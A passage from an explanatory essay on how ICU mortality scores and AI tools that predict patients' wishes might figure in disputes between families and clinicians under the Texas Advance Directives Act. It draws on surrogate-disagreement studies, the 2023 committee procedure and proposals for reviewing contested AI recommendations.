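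A recommendation could still influence treatment, since a single question in the record seems to have led to earlier comfort-care orders in North Carolina. The labelling proposal includes MEDLOG, a system that would record what AI tools do in hospitals and the clinical context, though probably not the conversation on the daughter's phone. If the log also included what patients had said they wanted, researchers could compare each recommendation with those wishes and with the treatment that followed.

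## Prognostic scores and the Texas law when families and clinicians disagree

Suppose the widow is still on the ventilator after two weeks. Her doctors now want to stop it, but her daughter wants her to have the tracheostomy. Most families and doctors in this position talk until they agree or one side gives way. If neither happens, Texas law lets the hospital stop life support over the daughter's objection after following a set procedure. A mortality score or a prediction of the widow's wishes could influence that procedure at several points, but it could resolve only part of the disagreement.

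### What they might disagree about

Let s be the chance that the mother gets home if treatment continues, and t the smallest chance for which she would accept weeks on a machine. She would choose to continue if

s > t

The daughter and the doctors may disagree about s, a question of fact, or about t, a question about the mother's wishes. Even if they agree on both, they may disagree about whether the treatment is worth giving. The doctors may think it wrong to put anyone through the treatment for a 2% chance, even someone who would have accepted those odds.

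A mortality score is relevant to s, although a patient may survive without getting home. A preference predictor is relevant to t. Neither tool can show whether doctors should provide a treatment they consider wrong.

Even a good forecast may not settle the dispute. Suppose a patient's daughter believes her mother would want to stay on a ventilator for a 5% chance of recovery, and the doctors believe she would want at least a 20% chance. If a model convinces everyone that the chance is 10%, they will still disagree about the ventilator. They would agree only if the forecast were below 5% or above 20%.

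In practice, it is hard to tell which disagreement people are having. Douglas, Daly and Lipson (2017), in *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care*, asked 264 relatives and 54 doctors in three intensive care units to mark on a scale how far a patient's care should aim at survival or at quality of life. Relatives and doctors disagreed in 36.4% of cases at the start and 55.4% fifteen days later. Some of the rise may have come from easier cases dropping out as patients died or went home. A mark on the scale can also reflect either what the patient wants or what the person marking it thinks is sensible.

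Doctors' values can also affect what sounds like a forecast. According to *Burying our mistakes*, one of the strongest predictors of a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment is the doctor's belief that the patient would be left severely disabled. A doctor who tells a patient's daughter that her mother "won't do well" may mean that her mother will die, or that she will live in a condition the doctor would not want for himself or herself.

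### What families make of a forecast

Families and clinicians often disagree about the facts. *Conflicts on Prognosis Occur Over Half the Time* reports on a 2016 study by Douglas White and colleagues, who questioned 229 surrogates and 99 doctors about 174 patients in four intensive care units. In 122 instances (53%), the surrogate's estimate of the patient's chances differed from the doctor's by more than 20 percentage points.

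The researchers separated two causes of disagreement, which were misunderstanding the doctor's estimate and holding a different belief about the prognosis. Of the 110 instances with a known cause, 65 involved both, 38 only misunderstanding, and seven only a difference in belief. Misunderstanding therefore played a part in 103 instances, which is a good argument for clearer communication. But in 72 the surrogate held a different belief, and understanding the doctor's estimate would not necessarily have changed her mind.

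Doctors cause some of the misunderstanding. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* describes a randomised trial with 302 relatives of people who, like the widow, had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The relatives watched a video of a doctor who expected the patient to die. They thought the doctor was more hopeful when the answer to a question about the likely outcome was indirect than when it was direct.

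Giving relatives a number may not be enough, because some doubt that anyone can predict survival. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* covers a study in which surrogates gave this reason for interpreting a prognosis differently from the doctor. The researchers were not persuaded that it explained the results. Doubt alone should make some surrogates more optimistic than the doctor and others more pessimistic, but these surrogates were consistently more optimistic.

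Surrogates are also less accurate than doctors at predicting death in hospital, according to *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*. The same paper cites a review, based mostly on older studies, in which doctors predicted individual patients' outcomes better than severity scores did. Newer models may be more accurate than doctors, but a hospital that wants to use a score to resolve a disagreement with a family should first check that it predicts outcomes more accurately than the doctor involved.

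*Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (Cox, White and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that tested giving a forecast to families facing a decision like the daughter's. The trial included 277 patients who had been on a ventilator for at least ten days, and 416 surrogates. According to NEJM Journal Watch, one group used a web tool that combined a model's prognosis with questions about goals of care, and then met the clinicians. The other group had only the meeting. About 60% of the patients were alive six months later.

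Healio's *Decision aid does not alter surrogate choices for patients with mechanical ventilation* (2019) reports that the aid did not bring surrogates and clinicians closer on prognosis or change treatment goals or clinical outcomes. Duke Health reports that families felt less conflicted about their decisions but had no less depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

The tool also recommended a treatment goal based on relatives' answers about the patient's values. *Unexpected Findings on Web-Based Tool for ICU Surrogates* reports that families disregarded the recommendation in more than half of cases, often choosing more aggressive treatment than the patient's values suggested. They may have put their own hopes first, or known something the questions didn't cover, or the tool may have drawn the wrong conclusion from their answers. Since 60% of patients survived for six months, families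 who chose more treatment were not necessarily in denial.

This is some evidence against the fear that relatives will simply obey a computer. But the tool had no power over these families, and their doctors were not threatening to stop treatment.

### How a Texas hospital can stop treatment

The Texas Advance Directives Act dates from 1999. Thaddeus Pope, a law professor who studies these disputes, told the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Changes to Texas End-of-Life Procedures* that legislators had introduced more than 40 bills to amend it since the early 2000s, and almost all had failed. The 2023 amendments passed after the Texas Medical Association and the campaign group Texas Right to Life had both vetted them. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) now sets out these steps:

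1. The attending doctor refuses to follow the surrogate's decision or the patient's advance directive. The procedure covers only patients who lack capacity or cannot communicate.
2. An ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The attending doctor cannot sit on it, and life support continues during the review.
3. The hospital notifies the surrogate in writing at least seven days before the committee meets, unless both sides agree to meet sooner. Staff start looking for another doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment.
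4. The surrogate can attend with close relatives and up to four other people, such as a lawyer or another doctor, and can argue her case. The committee then deliberates without her and without the clinicians treating the patient.
5. If the committee agrees that the treatment is medically inappropriate, the surrogate receives a written explanation.
6. Life support continues for 25 days after a further notice, which the hospital can issue with the decision. After that, the doctor and the hospital no longer have to provide it. Pain relief continues, and so do artificial food and fluids, unless one of several medical exceptions applies or the patient or surrogate had clearly refused them.

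Before 2023, according to the Texas Legislature's amending act, families got 48 hours' notice of the committee meeting, and the hospital's duty could end ten days after it. The shortest time from first notice to the end of that duty has risen from about 12 days to about 32, unless the family agrees to an earlier meeting. That is long enough to see whether a forecast made in the second week was too pessimistic, but the procedure does not require the committee to reconsider.

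The daughter can ask a court to extend the 25 days, but the judge can do so only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a doctor or hospital that will provide the treatment. Proving that the committee had misjudged her mother's chances would not help her under this provision.

Under the amendments, the doctors may also have to perform the tracheostomy she wants if it would make another hospital more likely to accept her mother as a transfer, provided that they consider it medically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The 25 days then start after the operation.

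A family that wants treatment to stop can also get a committee review and help with a transfer if the doctor refuses. But the procedure imposes a deadline only on families who want more treatment, not on doctors who refuse to stop.

Few hospitals seem to use the procedure. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports from hospitals in the last four months of 2023, the first four after the amendments took effect. Hospitals have 180 days to report a case, so that figure means little, but later reports also show almost no use, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026).

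The blog offers four possible explanations. Hospitals may be settling disputes informally, doctors may be giving in to avoid a cumbersome process and bad publicity, or hospitals may be failing to report. Families may also be giving in because they know the hospital will win. If many families do this, the law has a large effect on treatment that the number of formal cases doesn't show.

### Where a score could enter

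The committee must consider the patient's well-being and five specific questions. The procedure mentions neither risk scores nor software, but a tool could contribute to the answers:

| What the committee considers | What a tool could contribute | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether treatment would prolong dying or hasten death | A mortality score | How high a risk of death counts as dying |
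| Whether it would cause severe physical pain that its benefit doesn't outweigh | Little, unless it predicts pain | How to weigh pain against a longer life |
| Whether it would seriously worsen life-threatening problems without enough benefit | A forecast of what the treatment will do | How much benefit is enough |
| Whether it fits the prevailing standard of care | Figures on what other hospitals do | Whether a common use of scores becomes part of the standard |
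| Whether it goes against the patient's clearly documented desires | A search of her records | Whether a prediction could count |

A mortality score is most relevant to the first question. Suppose the model puts the widow's risk of death at 80%. If the figure is right, 20 of every 100 such patients will survive, and for them the ventilator is not prolonging the process of dying. The law gives no threshold, so the committee has to decide whether 80%, 95% or 99% is enough. The score may also be too high if the model learned from patients whose doctors had stopped treatment.

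A Texas doctor can issue a DNR order without the surrogate's agreement if the patient's death is imminent "within minutes to hours" whether or not staff attempt resuscitation. The order must also be medically appropriate and must not contradict directions the patient gave while competent. A score that estimates the risk of death within 30 or 180 days can't establish that a patient has only hours left.

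The law also bars the committee from judging the patient's quality of life, which could make some scores unsuitable. A decision based on the five questions doesn't legally count as such a judgement. That definition is generous, since it is hard to weigh pain against a longer life without some view of what that life is worth. But a neurological score that combines death and severe disability into one "poor outcome" would go further, because it would treat survival with severe disability as equivalent to death before the committee had discussed the case.

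The law also bars the committee from considering a disability the patient had before admission, unless it is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. But a model may have used that disability to calculate the risk. Committee members who see only the final percentage can't tell how much the disability contributed, so they would need to know the inputs and would probably need someone to recalculate the score.

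A preference prediction has less of a place in the procedure. Even if a personalised model gave a 90% chance that the widow would refuse the ventilator, its output would hardly count as a desire she had clearly documented, though an old email in which she refused one might. On this point, Texas law fits Marchegiani's retriever, which finds a patient's own words, better than a predictor. A prediction that she would *want* the ventilator would carry even less weight, because none of the five questions is about whether the patient wanted treatment. The committee can find treatment inappropriate even if the patient requested it in an advance directive.

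The surrogate can obtain the medical record for the whole admission and any reasonably available diagnostic results. The statute does not specify whether these include a risk score that software calculated in the background. If they don't, the daughter could be arguing with people who have seen the score when she hasn't.

A newer law partly addresses this. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review the records the AI creates. Predicting a patient's wishes probably does not count as diagnosis, however. Practitioners must also disclose their use of AI to their patients, but the widow is sedated, and the act does not mention surrogates or ethics committees. According to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a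 second law requires health care providers to inform patients or their guardians. The daughter may be the surrogate without being a court-appointed guardian, so her position under that summary is unclear.

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* requires hospitals to report dates, outcomes, and the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, but not whether a score or an AI tool played a part. The state's data therefore won't show how often this happens.

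### Evidence, pressure or a tie-breaker

The best argument for using a score is that it gives both sides evidence they can examine. If the daughter thinks her mother has a 60% chance and the doctors think 10%, they can discuss what kinds of patients the forecast came from and whether those patients kept getting treatment. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, similarly suggested that software that predicts patients' wishes might serve as a "launchpad" for discussion (Belanger, 2025, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, Ars Technica). He also suggested that hospitals might do better to invest in AI that improves prognosis than in AI that predicts what a patient would want.

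A prognostic score can look like more evidence than it is. Suppose a doctor and a model both put a patient's risk of death at 80%. If the two estimates were independent and the patient's daughter had started out thinking the odds were even, together they would raise the odds of death to 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But the doctor and the model have probably used the same blood tests and the same diagnosis. If the model adds no new information, the risk is still 80%. A doctor who tells the family that the model gave the same result should explain that both estimates may rest on the same evidence.

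The same score can also put pressure on a family. In the trial by Cox and colleagues, relatives could ignore the tool's recommendation. In Texas, the daughter might first see the score after the hospital has told her that a committee will meet in a week. She may reasonably conclude that the decision has already been made and stop arguing, even if the score hasn't changed her mind about her mother's chances or wishes.

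Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that clinicians could come under pressure too. If a doctor has 24 critically ill patients to see in one day and a relative resists sitting down to talk, both might settle for the model's answer. Moin hopes a prediction will never outweigh the opinion of a human surrogate who has lived with the patient.

Using a score as a tie-breaker is harder to defend. It makes some sense if the two sides disagree only about survival and agree in advance what they will do at each level of risk. Otherwise someone has to choose a threshold, which will favour one side. Letting a preference predictor break a tie has a different problem. Robert Truog, a bioethicist, and Sean Morrison, a palliative care doctor, argue that AI should never replace human surrogates in decisions about resuscitation. Morrison told Belanger that choices about hypothetical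 situations don't match the ones people make in real time, and that better prediction can't fix this. Truog says the answer to whether a patient would want CPR is almost always "it depends", and that he would want his wife, or someone else who knew him well, to decide for him.

A committee that asked a general-purpose language model to settle the disagreement would face the same difficulty. In the tests described in the previous section, models gave nearly the same answer every time, even in cases that divided the physicians. The committee might mistake that consistency for a sign that the question has a right answer.

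### When the software disagrees with the surrogate

Muhammad Ahmad, whose work on fairness appears above, proposes that contested outputs from an AI surrogate should trigger an ethics review. Families and clinicians could challenge a recommendation, and people would then discuss it, preferably on an ethics committee or oversight board. The hospital would record whether staff accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation. Ahmad's wording covers any contested output, whether a relative or a doctor disputes it.

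The proposal has the merit of leaving the decision to people, but it could produce a great many reviews. Ahmad told Belanger that his aim is a model that predicts patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly what relatives already achieve. If the model is right 67% of the time, the relative 68%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on a yes-or-no question in

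(0.67 × 0.32) + (0.33 × 0.68) ≈ 44%

of cases. Few ethics committees could review that many. In slightly more than half of those disagreements the software would be the one in error, so the disagreement itself is poor evidence that the relative has made a mistake.

A review also burdens only the families who disagree with the software, since they have to explain themselves to a committee. The comfort-care prompt in North Carolina had a similar bias, since only doctors who hadn't offered comfort care had to give a reason. In Texas the burden could be heavier, because the committee that hears the family may be the one that can allow doctors to stop treatment. Software can't start the legal procedure, which requires a doctor's refusal, but a hospital would do well to send disagreements with the software to a separate group that can only advise.

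It could also limit reviews to cases where the software finds something specific, such as a recent message the daughter hadn't mentioned, in which the mother refused a ventilator. The reviewers would then have words to interpret, rather than just a prediction to compare with another guess.

Experts told Belanger that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate by October 2025, so nobody could yet have measured how one affects disputes with families. Ahmad's project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle had not enrolled any patients. His models use data the hospital already collects, including injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographics. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and says what she would have wanted. Moin objects that the treatment may have changed her mind.

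Moin's other objection concerns patients with no relatives or friends to decide for them. She expects hospitals to want the software most for these patients, but nobody can establish what they would have chosen, so nobody can measure how often the software is wrong about them. A review that starts only when someone contests the output would also tend to miss these patients, because they have no one to object for them. Ahmad wants every recommendation to pass through clinicians and ethics oversight, which would cover them if the reviewers have time to look for evidence of what the patient wanted.
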